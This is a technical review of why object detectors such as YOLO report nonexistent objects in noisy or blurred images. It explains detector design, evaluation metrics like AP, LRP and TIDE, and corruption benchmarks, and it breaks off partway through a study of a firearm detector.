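# Hallucinated detections: why object detectors report objects that are not there when images are noisy or blurred

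## What is a hallucinated detection?

An object detector is a program that finds objects in a photograph or video frame. For each one, it returns a rectangular box, a label such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems, robots, security cameras and factory inspection lines all use detectors. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks trained on photographs in which people have drawn and labelled the boxes. The usual collection for training and testing is COCO, a set of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object.

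A hallucinated detection is an error in which a detector reports an object where there is nothing, such as a person on an empty stretch of road. Detectors make this error occasionally, in addition to missing objects and mislabeling them, and noise or blur in the image can cause it.

### From pixels to boxes

When a detector of the YOLO family processes a street photograph of 640 by 640 pixels, the image first passes through the backbone, a stack of layers that turns pixels into features. A feature is a number that measures how strongly a visual pattern is present at a given place in the image. The early layers respond to edges, colours and fine texture, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns such as wheels or faces. The detector keeps features at several scales, typically on grids of 80 by 80 cells for small objects, 40 by 40 for medium ones and 20 by 20 for large ones.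 A part called the neck mixes the scales, so that a cell on the fine grid also carries information about its wider surroundings.

The head then uses the features to predict one box per grid cell and score it against every class. The three grids give 6,400 + 1,600 + 400 = 8,400 candidates, the number Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Ultralytics YOLO26* for the dense version of their newest model. With COCO's 80 classes, that makes 672,000 scores for one street photograph that may contain ten objects.

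Nearly all of those scores have to be low. The detector discards every candidate whose best score is below the confidence threshold, which is 0.25 by default in the YOLO series (Wu, He and colleagues, *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, 2025). A filter that has to reject so many candidates can be very accurate and still let through a sizeable number of false boxes, as Goswami points out in a short preprint, *False Detection (Positives and Negatives) in Object Detection* (2020). If one score in 100,000 were wrong, our street scene would have about seven wrong scores. These would probably produce fewer than seven separate boxes, since neighbouring cells draw on nearly the same pixels and tend to go wrong together.

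Neighbouring cells also tend to detect the same object, so a single car usually gets several boxes. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the next-highest remaining box. It does not remove an isolated false box, because no higher-scoring box overlaps it. YOLO26 also has a second head, which learns to give one box per object, skips the clean-up, and returns at most 300 boxes per image.

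One-stage detectors such as YOLO, SSD and RetinaNet score a dense grid of candidates in a single pass. Two-stage detectors, of which Faster R-CNN is the standard example, first run a small network that picks out regions likely to hold an object of any kind. A second stage then classifies each region as a type of object or as background, and adjusts its box.

Transformer detectors, which began with a model called DETR, replace the dense grid of predictions with a fixed number of learned queries. Each query gathers information from across the image and returns either one object or "no object". Training pairs each real object with exactly one query, so these detectors need no duplicate removal. In all three designs, a false box appears when a candidate's score crosses the threshold although no object is there.

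### Right boxes and wrong boxes

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with the ones that human annotators drew. The measure of agreement is the overlap, or IoU (intersection over union), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two 100-by-100-pixel boxes are offset horizontally by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their overlap is 0.67. If the offset is 50 pixels, the overlap is 0.33.

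A box is a true positive if it has the right class and overlaps a labelled object by more than a set limit, usually 0.5. Only one box per labelled object can count as correct, and if several qualify, it is the one with the largest overlap. Every other box is a false positive. A labelled object with no correct box is a missed object, or false negative. Most papers summarise these results as average precision, a score computed from the ranking of all boxes by confidence (mAP is its mean over classes). Missed objects and false positives both lower this score, so mAP can drop on noisy images even if the detector reports no objects that are not there.

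False positives come in several kinds. The limits below come from *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a tool for sorting detection errors.

| Kind of false positive | Overlap with a labelled object | Is it a hallucinated detection? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 0.5 or more, object of another class | No |
| Badly placed box | 0.1 to 0.5, object of the same class | No |
| Wrong label and badly placed | 0.1 to 0.5, object of another class | Occasionally |
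| Duplicate | 0.5 or more, same class, but another box already has the object | No |
| Background error | Below 0.1 with every labelled object | Often |

A hallucinated detection is a box with a confidence score above the threshold, drawn where the scene contains no object that the box could represent. An object here is any separate thing with its own outline, whether or not the detector has a class for it. The last column uses this definition.

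The definition refers to the scene, while a background error depends only on the labels, which are incomplete. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that in a random sample of 600 COCO images with 4,666 objects, the original labels lacked 13.1% of the objects, and even the improved labels lacked 6.1%. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024) gives apples and donuts as examples of unlabelled objects. A detector that correctly boxes an unlabelled donut will usually be charged with a background error. When Bolya and colleagues looked at the 100 most confident background errors of Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector, on COCO, they traced 50 of them to bad annotations. At least among confident boxes, then, a count of background errors can greatly overstate how often a detector hallucinates. The count can also miss some hallucinations. For example, a phantom pedestrian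 whose box overlaps a parked car by 0.3 is counted as a wrong label in a bad position.

Comparing detections on two copies of the same image avoids much of this problem. A corruption-induced detection is a hallucinated detection that appears on the noisy or blurred copy but not on the clean one. The box on the unlabelled donut will usually appear on both copies, so it won't be counted. But if the donut scores 0.24 on the clean copy and 0.26 on the noisy one, it crosses the threshold and looks like a new detection, and only a person looking at the image can tell that the donut is real.

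### Hard cases

*Giving AI a Headache* (Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a YOLO detector on footage from a webcam shaken with sound, and it categorizes two errors differently from the definition above. In one frame, the label on a traffic light changes to "person". The paper lists this as a spurious detection, meaning an object where none was present, but under the definition above it is a wrong label because the box is on the traffic light. In another frame, the detector loses some zebras and labels a piece of road "person". The paper lists this as a misclassification, but it is a hallucinated detection because road surface is not a separate thing with an outline. The zebras are missed objects. The scheme of Bolya and colleagues agrees with the definition above on both "person" errors, provided that the traffic light has a ground-truth label and the box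 on the road has little or no overlap with any labelled object. Anyone comparing counts across papers has to check how each paper categorized its errors.

A car would brake for the false person in either frame, but the two errors have different explanations. The network misclassified the features of a real object when it reported a person at the traffic light, while on the road it had only surface texture and whatever the disturbance added.

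A mannequin labelled "person" is not a hallucinated detection, because the box clearly marks the mannequin. The annotators' rules determine whether it is an error, and Bolya and colleagues list mannequins among the ambiguous cases.

A detector can also mislabel a real object whose class it never learned, for example by reporting a camel as a "horse". The scoring rules will usually still record this as a background error, because a dataset without a camel class has no box around the camel.

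A box around a poster of a car does not count as hallucinated in this report, because the poster is a real object and the box marks the picture on it. A reflection in a mirror or shop window is a harder case, because there is no car at that spot. It doesn't count as hallucinated either, because the box still corresponds to a car and the detector has responded to how a car looks. Such detections can still cause real problems, for example when a vehicle brakes for a poster. Shadows and puddles remain doubtful, and reasonable annotators will disagree about them.

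### One word, three causes

Researchers use "hallucination" for false boxes with quite different causes. Some appear because the image was corrupted somewhere between the scene and the network, as in the webcam footage.

Unfamiliar objects can also cause false detections. Wu and colleagues define hallucination as a confident prediction on an out-of-distribution input, meaning content that belongs to none of the classes the detector learned. They gave a YOLO detector trained on road scenes 1,000 images of things that resemble its classes without belonging to them, and it returned 701 boxes. On another 1,000 images, showing very different things or no recognisable object at all, it returned 666. None of these images had added noise or blur. The counts combine wrong labels on real objects with boxes on nothing, so they do not measure hallucinated detections in the sense used here. Bad labels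 are also a problem in this field. Wu and colleagues estimate that about 13% of the detected objects in an older test set, which supposedly contained only unfamiliar objects, belonged to classes the detector knew.

The remaining cause is context that usually accompanies an object. *Hallucination in Object Detection* (Kayhan, Vredebregt and van Gemert, 2021) showed that detectors sometimes draw a box where a missing bicycle part would normally be.

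This report focuses on corrupted pixels and discusses the other two causes where they help explain that one. The causes overlap a little, since a very noisy photograph of a familiar street is also unlike the training data. "Out-of-distribution" can therefore refer to image quality as well as content.

Work on language models that describe images uses "hallucination" in yet another sense. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, object hallucination refers to false statements in text, such as a caption that mentions a dog when the photograph has none. Such a caption need not give the dog a location in the image.

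### Noise and blur

A corruption is a change to the image that, unlike an adversarial attack, is not designed to make the model fail. Test sets usually include each corruption at several severities, often on a scale from 1 (mild) to 5 (heavy).

Gaussian noise imitates the electronic noise of a camera sensor. It adds an independent random number to every pixel value:

$$y_i = x_i + n_i, \qquad n_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

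Here $x_i$ is the clean value on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), $n_i$ is the random number, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Software then sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. With $\sigma = 0.1$, about two thirds of the values change by less than a tenth of the full range, and the image looks grainy all over.

Shot noise occurs because photons arrive at random. A pixel that collects 100 photons on average will typically be off by about 10, or 10%, while one that collects 10,000 will be off by about 100, or 1%. Shot noise is therefore worst in night scenes. Impulse noise replaces a scattered few pixels with extreme values, often pure black or pure white. Faulty sensor elements or transmission errors can cause it.

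Blur averages each pixel with its neighbours. In defocus blur, the lens is out of focus and each point of the scene spreads over a small disc, so the averaging runs in all directions. In motion blur, the camera or an object moves during the exposure, so the averaging runs along the path of the movement and a headlight becomes a streak. Both kinds of blur remove fine detail from the image, whereas noise adds fine detail that the scene does not have, so there is no obvious reason to expect blur and noise to produce false boxes equally often.

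### What a false box costs

At ten frames a second, a security camera analyses 864,000 frames a day. One hallucinated person per 100,000 frames would cause eight or nine false alarms a day, unless the system waits for a box to persist over several frames before it reacts. That delay matters little for a burglar alarm but much more for a car, which may have to brake within a fraction of a second for a real person.

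Needless braking happens on real roads. In February 2022 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into unexpected braking by Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y after receiving 354 complaints (NHTSA, 2022). By the time it closed on 29 June 2026, the investigation covered 695,000 cars and 1,182 complaints, with no crashes or injuries (NHTSA, 2026). Tesla had changed the software early in 2022. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the closure, and the regulator judged the hazard to be low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

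*Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* reports that drivers described losing 10 to 20 miles per hour at highway speed with no vehicle in front of them. Complaints rose after Tesla dropped radar in 2021 and relied on cameras alone, as one would expect if false detections were the cause. They also rose after the announcement of a braking recall that year, so publicity may explain part of the increase. The complaints don't establish that false detections slowed the cars, because the braking would have looked much the same to the driver if the car had used a wrong speed limit or misjudged the distance to a car in the next lane.

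## How are hallucinated detections counted?

Studies of detectors on noisy or blurred images usually report average precision (AP), which is a poor guide to the number of false boxes. AP combines two simpler measures. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds:

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

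Here $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of true positives, false positives and missed objects. Both measures depend on the confidence threshold, because a lower threshold lets through more correct boxes and more wrong ones.

To compute AP for one class, evaluation software sorts all boxes of that class, from all test images, from highest to lowest confidence. It works down the list and calculates precision and recall after each box, which gives a curve of precision against recall. Precision goes up and down along this curve, so the software smooths it by using, at each level of recall, the highest precision found at that recall or higher. AP is the area under the smoothed curve. COCO's main score averages AP over all 80 classes and over ten overlap limits from 0.5 to 0.95.

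### Why average precision is not enough

Suppose the test images contain ten cars, and a detector finds eight of them and reports nothing else. Precision is 1 until recall reaches 0.8, where the curve ends, so AP is 0.80.

Now suppose the detector also reports 100 false cars, all with lower confidence than the eight correct detections. Precision over the whole list drops to 8/108, or about 7%. AP is still 0.80, because the false boxes rank below the last correct one and recall never exceeds 0.8.

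If the detector instead reports just five false cars but ranks them above the real ones, precision after the $k$-th real car is $k/(k+5)$. Precision peaks at 8/13 after the eighth real car, and smoothing extends that value over the whole curve. AP falls to 0.8 × 8/13, or about 0.49.

A detector that finds five of the ten cars and reports no false ones has an AP of 0.50. So if noise lowers AP from 0.80 to about 0.50, the detector may have started reporting five nonexistent cars with very high confidence, or it may have stopped detecting three real ones.

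Adding boxes that are mostly false can even raise AP. If the last of the 100 low-ranked boxes lands on one of the two missed cars, AP rises to 0.808. *Noise-Aware Evaluation of Object Detectors* (Murrugarra-Llerena and Jung) cites earlier work by Jena and colleagues, who found that AP can improve significantly even when a detector adds false positives at the high-recall end of the curve.

AP therefore rewards a detector for reporting as many boxes as possible. *One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) points out that AP is highest with no confidence threshold. COCO's rules allow 100 boxes per image, so a detector can report up to 500,000 boxes on the 5,000 validation images, which contain only 36,781 labelled objects.

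*Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors* (Borji, 2020) shows that AP can change little when a detector returns many more boxes. Borji placed single COCO objects on a plain white background and on white noise. The one-stage detector FCOS returned about 35 boxes per image on white and 63 on noise, but its AP (on a scale of 0 to 100) only fell from 34.5 to 34.2. SSD went from 61 boxes to 97, and its AP fell from 27.4 to 26.0. Faster R-CNN returned just under six boxes per image on both backgrounds. These counts include boxes on empty background as well as duplicates and badly placed boxes around the object. Most of the boxes probably had low scores, so a user with a normal threshold would have seen far fewer.

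### Counts at a fixed threshold

The most direct measure is the number of false positives per image. For $N$ images and a confidence threshold $t$, it is

$$\text{FPPI}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} FP_i(t)$$

where $FP_i(t)$ is the number of wrong boxes in image $i$ with a score of at least $t$. A detector that reports 50 wrong boxes on 1,000 images has a value of 0.05. It doesn't matter how those boxes rank against correct ones.

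The result depends on $t$, so some researchers repeat the count at several thresholds. *Heatmap Guided Query Transformers for Robust Astrocyte Detection across Immunostains and Resolutions* (2025), a study of detectors for a type of brain cell, uses 19 thresholds from 0.95 to 0.05 and plots the share of cells found against false positives per image. *On Moving Object Segmentation from Monocular Video with Transformers* (2024) averages the counts at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The average depends less on one arbitrary threshold, but it doesn't give the count at the single threshold someone would use in practice.

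It helps to report missed objects in the same way, because they can increase while false positives decrease. *ContextShift* (2026) reports both for photographs in which a single object has received a new natural background, with no added noise or blur. All five detectors in its summary, including a version of YOLO26, missed 90% to 227% more objects per image and reported 33% to 61% fewer false positives.

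The number of false positives per image includes wrong labels, badly placed boxes and duplicates, all of which noise can cause. Counting only background errors, where the detector reports an object in the background, gives a closer measure of hallucinated detections.

Oksuz and colleagues' own proposal, the localisation-recall-precision (LRP) error, also uses a fixed threshold:

$$\text{LRP} = \frac{1}{TP+FP+FN}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{TP}\frac{1-\text{IoU}_i}{1-\tau} + FP + FN\right)$$

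$\text{IoU}_i$ is the overlap between the $i$-th correct box and its object, and $\tau$ is the overlap limit, normally 0.5. Each false positive or missed object adds 1 to the total in the brackets, while a correct box adds something between 0 and 1 depending on how badly it fits. The error has separate components for localisation, false positives and missed objects. The false-positive component is the share of reported boxes that are wrong:

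$$\text{LRP}_{FP} = \frac{FP}{TP+FP} = 1 - P$$

Oksuz and colleagues illustrate this with two sets of detections that have the same AP. In the first, half of the boxes are false and no object is missed. In the second, every box is correct but half of the objects are missed. Both sets have an LRP error of 0.50, but the false-positive component is 0.50 for the first and 0 for the second.

This component is the share of reported boxes that are false, so it can rise without any new false boxes. Suppose a detector reports eight correct boxes and two false ones on a clean image. On the noisy copy, it loses five of the correct boxes and keeps the same two false ones. The component doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, while a count of false boxes per image stays at two.

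The LRP error also has an "optimal" version, which uses the threshold that gives the lowest error for each class. With the 100 low-ranked false cars, the best threshold would exclude them all, so the false-positive component would be 0. This version helps someone choose a threshold, but a user who runs the detector at a lower one will still see the false cars.

### How much AP each type of error costs

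The tool TIDE instead sorts errors into six types. Five are the kinds of false positive in the table above, which uses TIDE's categories. The sixth covers missed objects not already explained by a wrong label or a badly placed box.

To measure the cost of one type, Bolya and colleagues correct all errors of that type in the detector's output and compute AP again. They call each correction an oracle:

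$$\Delta AP_o = AP_o - AP$$

The oracle corrects wrong labels and moves badly placed boxes onto their objects. It deletes duplicates, background errors, and boxes that are both mislabelled and badly placed. For missed objects, it shortens the list of objects the detector had to find.

In the example with five false cars ranked first, deleting those cars raises AP from 0.49 to 0.80, so background errors lower AP by 0.31, assuming all five false cars are on empty background. Taking the two missed cars off the list raises AP from 0.49 to 0.62, so missed objects lower it by 0.12. Background errors account for 0.31 of the combined 0.43, or about 71%. The two gains add up to less than the 0.51 gap to a perfect score because each correction raises AP more after the other has been made.

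For the same reason, Bolya and colleagues start from the original output for each error type. COCO's older analysis tool corrects one type after another without undoing the earlier corrections, so the order affects the results. In the example, the measured loss from background errors is 0.31 if the tool corrects them first and 0.38 if it corrects them last. In real results for Mask R-CNN, background errors also look much less important when the tool corrects them before wrong labels.

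Like AP, TIDE can miss false detections that rank low. Deleting the 100 false cars does not change AP, so TIDE reports no background error. If those cars have scores around 0.3 and the threshold is 0.25, the user still sees all 100.

The table compares the measures on the example. All false boxes are on background and all correct boxes fit perfectly.

| Output for ten real cars | AP | False boxes | Cost of background errors in TIDE | False-positive component of LRP |
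|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 found, none invented | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 found, 100 invented and ranked last | 0.80 | 100 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 8 found, 5 invented and ranked first | 0.49 | 5 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 5 found, none invented | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### The standard scores for corrupted images

The usual benchmark scores for corrupted images come from Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*. They applied 15 corruptions at five severities to three standard test sets. Seven of the 15 are types of noise or blur, and the rest include snow, fog and JPEG compression. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) is the average score over all 75 combinations:

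$$\text{mPC} = \frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5} AP_{c,s}$$

$AP_{c,s}$ is the detector's AP on images with corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides this by the AP on clean images:

$$\text{rPC} = \frac{\text{mPC}}{AP_{\text{clean}}}$$

A Faster R-CNN with a clean AP of 36.3 and an mPC of 18.2 on COCO therefore has an rPC of about 50%.

Both scores are computed only from AP, so they mix invented and missed objects just as AP does. rPC would be 62% if corruption changed the first row of the table into the third, and 63% if it changed the first row into the fourth. Averaging over 15 corruptions can also hide a rise in false boxes under one type of noise.

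### A paired test

The best way to isolate the effect of noise or blur is to compare two copies of the same image. The test has these steps:

1. Make a corrupted copy of a clean image without moving anything in it.
2. Run the same detector on both copies with the same settings and the same confidence threshold.
3. For each box on the corrupted copy, look for a box of the same class on the clean copy that overlaps it by at least 0.5. If there is none, the box is new.
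4. Compare the new boxes with the labels. Boxes that overlap a labelled object by 0.1 or more are usually wrong labels, duplicates or badly placed boxes, but a person should check them for cases like the phantom pedestrian partly in front of a parked car.
5. Have a person look at the remaining boxes on the clean copy, and discard any that mark a real object without a label.
6. Count the boxes that are left and divide by the number of images.

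The result is the number of corruption-induced detections per image. Reversing the comparison shows which hallucinated detections have disappeared. Suppose 1,000 clean images have 60 hallucinated detections and their noisy copies have 75. The total rises by 15, but the noise may have caused 40 new ones and removed 25 old ones. The same comparison also shows which real objects the detector found in the clean image but missed in the corrupted copy, so one test counts hallucinated and missed objects separately.

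Boxes below the threshold are also worth saving, because they record how much a false box's score rose when noise was added. A false box counts as new whether its score rises from just below the threshold to just above it or from 0.02 to 0.80, but the larger rise is much stronger evidence that the noise created the detection.

Some corruptions don't suit this test. Elastic distortion, for example, bends the image and moves objects away from their labels, so a correct box can be counted as a new false one.

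### Choosing a threshold and repeating the noise

A score of 0.3 from one detector doesn't mean the same as a score of 0.3 from another. Using the same threshold for both can therefore make one look worse just because it gives higher scores to everything. One solution is to set each detector's threshold so that all of them produce the same number of false positives per image. *Anatomy-Decomposed Chest Computed Tomography (CT) Projections as Scalable Supervision for Bone Suppression* (2026) sets each lesion detector's threshold at two false positives per chest X-ray and uses that threshold for both groups of lesions it compares.

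Researchers testing the effect of noise or blur should set that threshold on clean images and keep it the same for the corrupted ones. If they readjust it on the corrupted images until the number of false positives matches the clean-image count, they remove the increase they wanted to measure, and the detector misses more objects instead.

Noise is random, so two noisy copies of one photograph can produce different boxes. MMDetection's *Corruption Benchmarking*, a guide to a widely used detection toolbox, warns that benchmark results may vary slightly for this reason. The variation may not matter much in an average over thousands of images, but it matters to anyone investigating why a particular box appeared.

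Running the detector on ten noisy copies of each image would show whether a false box recurs. If the box appears in nine copies, something in the scene probably contributes to it, whereas a box that appears in only one probably depends on the exact noise pattern. Because the ten copies are not independent images, researchers calculating a margin of error should resample whole photographs together with all their copies.

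### Images with nothing to find

False positives are much easier to count in images without target objects, because every reported box is one. AP is undefined for a test set made only of such images, since recall would require dividing by zero. The false-positive component of LRP doesn't help either, because it equals 1 whether the detector reports one box or fifty. The number of boxes per image and the share of images with at least one box both work. In a related field, *Is There Really a Camouflaged Object?* (2026) adds a false-positive rate on images with no camouflaged object, because the usual measures there rest on the assumption that each image contains one.

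Test sets of this kind have to be large. If a detector reports nothing on $N$ independent empty images, its true false-detection rate can still be as high as about $3/N$ per image, at 95% confidence. For 5,000 images that is 0.0006, so the security camera mentioned earlier, with 864,000 frames a day, could produce around 520 false alarms a day. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 empty images with no false boxes.

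An image of pure noise contains no scene, so nobody has to check whether the annotators missed an object, and any box must come from the noise and what the network learned in training. But a noisy street image also contains kerbs, shadows and wet patches. The noise may cause the detector to report one of these as a person, even if it never reports a person in noise alone. A more useful set of test images would include clean empty streets, the same streets with noise, and pure noise of the same strength.

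COCO-FP is a test set of clean images that contain none of COCO's 80 classes. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *From COCO to COCO-FP*, built it from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by their main object. They first removed categories that overlap with COCO's, which left about 600. They then ran Co-DETR, a strong transformer detector, on 50 images per category and dropped the categories that produced few or no boxes. From the remaining categories, they kept only images on which Co-DETR reported a box with a score above 0.3, and removed by hand any that contained a COCO object or several objects. Finally, they limited each category to its 100 highest-scoring images and removed categories that caused the same confusion as another. For example, koalas, sea lions and dugongs were all mistaken for bears, so they kept only the dugongs.

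Liu and colleagues add the resulting 3,772 images, in 50 categories, to COCO's 5,000 validation images. The extra images have no labelled objects to miss, so any loss of AP comes from false positives. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, AP fell from 72.8 to 65.7 for YOLOv9-E and from 72.8 to 65.0 for the transformer detector RT-DETR. Cascade R-CNN, a multi-stage detector, lost only 2.9 points. The newest models tested, such as YOLOv10, are from 2024, so there are no figures for later ones such as YOLO26.

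Most of the loss came from high-confidence boxes. YOLOv9-E's average precision on COCO fell from 55.6 to 50.2, but recovered to 54.5 when Liu and colleagues kept only boxes with confidence up to 0.3 on the extra images. Raising the confidence threshold enough to remove these false positives would also have removed many correct boxes.

However, many of them are not hallucinated detections in the sense used here. A dugong reported as a bear is a real animal with the wrong label, like the camel reported as a horse. The images were also selected because they fooled a strong detector, so the results do not measure how often detectors make such errors on ordinary photographs.

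Liu and colleagues also used TIDE to compare three detectors of increasing accuracy on ordinary COCO images: Mask R-CNN, RTMDet and YOLOv9. The better detectors made fewer errors of other types, but background errors stayed high. Progress in detection may have done little to prevent false boxes on background. Better detectors also find more of the real objects that COCO's annotators missed, and TIDE counts those as background errors. It is hard to say how much each of these contributes without a manual check.

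### When the labels are wrong

Missing labels can affect the count more than hallucinations do. In the COCO sample from *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, 13.1% of objects had no original label, which is about 610 objects, or roughly one per image. A detector that found every object and invented none would still get about one false positive per image. The original labels of Pascal VOC, an older benchmark, miss a larger share of objects, 18.6%.

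Unlabelled real objects also distort comparisons between clean and noisy images. Suppose a detector reports an average of one unlabelled real object and 0.05 hallucinated objects per clean image, but 0.5 and 0.25 per noisy image. The recorded false positives fall from 1.05 to 0.75 per image, although hallucinated detections have become five times as common. A drop in false positives under noise is therefore weak evidence that the detector is hallucinating fewer objects, a problem the paired test largely avoids.

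Imprecise labels matter less. Murrugarra-Llerena and Jung compared original and corrected COCO boxes for the same objects, after removing outliers, and found an average overlap of 0.89, or about 0.80 for objects that are small in both dimensions. Such differences can lower a small object's overlap with its detection below the 0.5 limit, so that a true positive counts as a badly placed box. They will rarely lower the overlap below 0.1, where the detection would count as a background error.

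### Severity 3 is not the same everywhere

Results from different studies are also hard to compare because "severity 3" has no fixed meaning. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) compared corruptions from three sources, each at five severity levels. Two of the sources have a corruption called "Gaussian blur", but their levels differ in appearance and measured strength. Across the sources, level 3 ranges from a barely measurable change to a severe one.

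The levels don't match within a single benchmark either. Becker and colleagues measured the standard corruptions on COCO images with several measures of image quality. One of them is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for pixel values between 0 and 1 is

$$\text{PSNR} = -10\log_{10}(\text{MSE})$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the clean and the corrupted pixels. A lower PSNR means a stronger corruption. At severity 3, Gaussian noise has a PSNR of 15.8 decibels and defocus blur has 22.2. This corresponds to typical pixel changes of about 16% and 8% of the full range, so the noise changes pixels about twice as much. Gaussian noise at severity 1 has 22.3 decibels, almost the same as defocus blur at severity 3.

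A higher severity level doesn't always mean a stronger corruption. Glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, is slightly weaker at level 2 than at level 1 by this measure.

Matching corruptions by PSNR would not fully solve the problem. At severity 3, Gaussian noise is stronger than motion blur by PSNR but weaker by SSIM, a measure of changes in image structure. Neither measure was designed to predict how a corruption will affect a detector. Becker and colleagues evaluate detectors by mAP, so their results also combine missed and invented objects.

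A claim that noise causes more hallucinated detections than blur "at the same severity" may therefore mean only that the benchmark's noise was stronger. A fairer comparison would give the actual noise level and blur width, and show false boxes per image over a range of strengths for each. It should also specify whether the noise was added before or after the image was resized for the detector, because resizing can weaken noise that is already there. For example, averaging each two-by-two block of pixels into one halves the standard deviation of noise that is independent between pixels.

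## Does noise make detectors invent objects, or mostly miss real ones?

Noise mostly makes detectors miss real objects. In the few studies that count both errors, noise multiplies the number of missed objects, while the number of false boxes changes much less and can even fall when the noise is heavy. The boxes that remain are more likely to be false, because correct boxes disappear faster than false ones.

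That answer covers false positives in general, because none of these studies separates boxes on empty background from wrong labels, duplicates and badly placed boxes. A literature search found no TIDE breakdown of errors on corrupted COCO images, no count of false positives per image at each severity for a current detector, and no test of such a detector on pure noise or noisy empty scenes. Someone may well have run these tests, but without the results there is no good estimate of how many hallucinated detections noise adds to the output of a detector like YOLO26.

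### The 2019 benchmark

Most work on corrupted images builds on the 2019 benchmark by Michaelis and colleagues, which applies 15 corruptions, at five severities, to the test images of Pascal VOC, COCO and Cityscapes (a set of street scenes). The benchmark's rules forbid training on any of the 15, because it is meant to test detectors on corruptions that were not in their training data. Researchers can use four other corruptions, including speckle noise and Gaussian blur, while tuning a model.

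Faster R-CNN kept 60% of its clean score on Pascal VOC, 50% on COCO and 33% on Cityscapes, where many objects are small. Most of the other detectors kept between 30% and 60%. The best, Hybrid Task Cascade, kept 65% on COCO.

The loss hardly depended on how good the backbone was. Four versions of Faster R-CNN with different backbones scored between 36.3 and 41.3 on clean COCO images, and all four lost about 18 points on corrupted ones. Detectors with the same basic backbone but more elaborate heads kept about half of their clean score, as the plain Faster R-CNN did. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that a better head can't recover much once corruption has damaged the features it uses.

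The scores don't show how much of the loss comes from missed objects, but the paper's opening picture shows a miss. Faster R-CNN labels a dragon "bird" in the clean image and doesn't report it at all in heavy snow.

### Newer detectors, same score

Recent tests cover newer detectors but mostly use the same kind of score. Both Becker and colleagues and *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) plot mAP on COCO against corruption severity for YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and the transformer detector RT-DETR. In the second paper, mAP falls steadily for all four as the corruption gets stronger.

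*OD-VIRAT* (2025), a benchmark of surveillance footage, reports that both Gaussian noise and motion blur at severity 5 reduce the mAP of RetinaNet and of Deformable-DETR, a transformer detector, to roughly a third. Niżeniec, Iwanowski and Gahbler (2026), in *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics*, compared YOLO versions 5 to 11 and found that strong blur and strong noise degraded performance the most on COCO. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) covers many more detectors, but only at severity 3.

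It isn't clear whether transformers cope better with degraded images. *Robust Onion* (2026) tested detectors that accept any class name as text, and the convolutional ones lost more accuracy than the transformers unless they had extra training. The largest YOLO-World model, for example, fell from 47.5 to 12.6 mAP on pixelated COCO images. *Benchmarking Object Detection Robustness against Real-World Corruptions* also favours transformers and concludes that one-stage and two-stage detectors are more likely to "miss detect" objects, which could mean missing them or detecting them wrongly. A study of wildfire detectors, described below, found the opposite ranking under noise.

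None of these mAP figures tells us whether the detectors reported more nonexistent objects. For that we need counts.

### Both errors counted: a firearm detector

The most complete counts come from a detector with two classes, handguns and long guns. In *On the influence of artificially distorted images in firearm detection performance*, Corral-Sanz (2024) trained YOLOv5m, a medium-sized model from 2020, without noisy or blurred images. The 892 test images contain 1,024 firearms, with at least one in each image. The confidence threshold stayed at 0.5 throughout, so the counts are comparable.

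The noise was salt-and-pepper, also called black-and-white impulse noise. The blur was Gaussian, with an averaging window (the kernel) 3, 9 or 13 pixels wide.

| Test images | Correct boxes | False positives | Missed firearms | Share of boxes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 848 | 73 as printed, probably 40 | 176 | 7.9%, or 4.5% with 40 |
| Noise, 1% of pixels | 576 | 56 | 448 | 8.9% |
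| Noise, 2% | 401 | 42 | 623 | 9.5% |
| Noise, 5% | 157 | 22 | 867 | 12.3% |
| Blur, kernel 3 | 843 | 53 | 181 | 5.9% |
| Blur, kernel 9 | 802 | 57 | 222 | 6.6% |
| Blur, kernel 13 | 792 | 58 | 232 | 6.8% |

The false-positive count for clean images looks like a mistake in the paper. Corral-Sanz reports 73 false positives and a precision of 0.955, but 848 correct boxes at that precision would mean only about 40. The separate figures for handguns and long guns give about 38. In every other row for these test images, the precision calculated from the printed counts matches the printed precision to within 0.001. A count of 73 would give a precision of 0.921, which the paper reports for a smaller version of YOLOv5 on the clean images, so the 73 may have been copied from that model's results by mistake.

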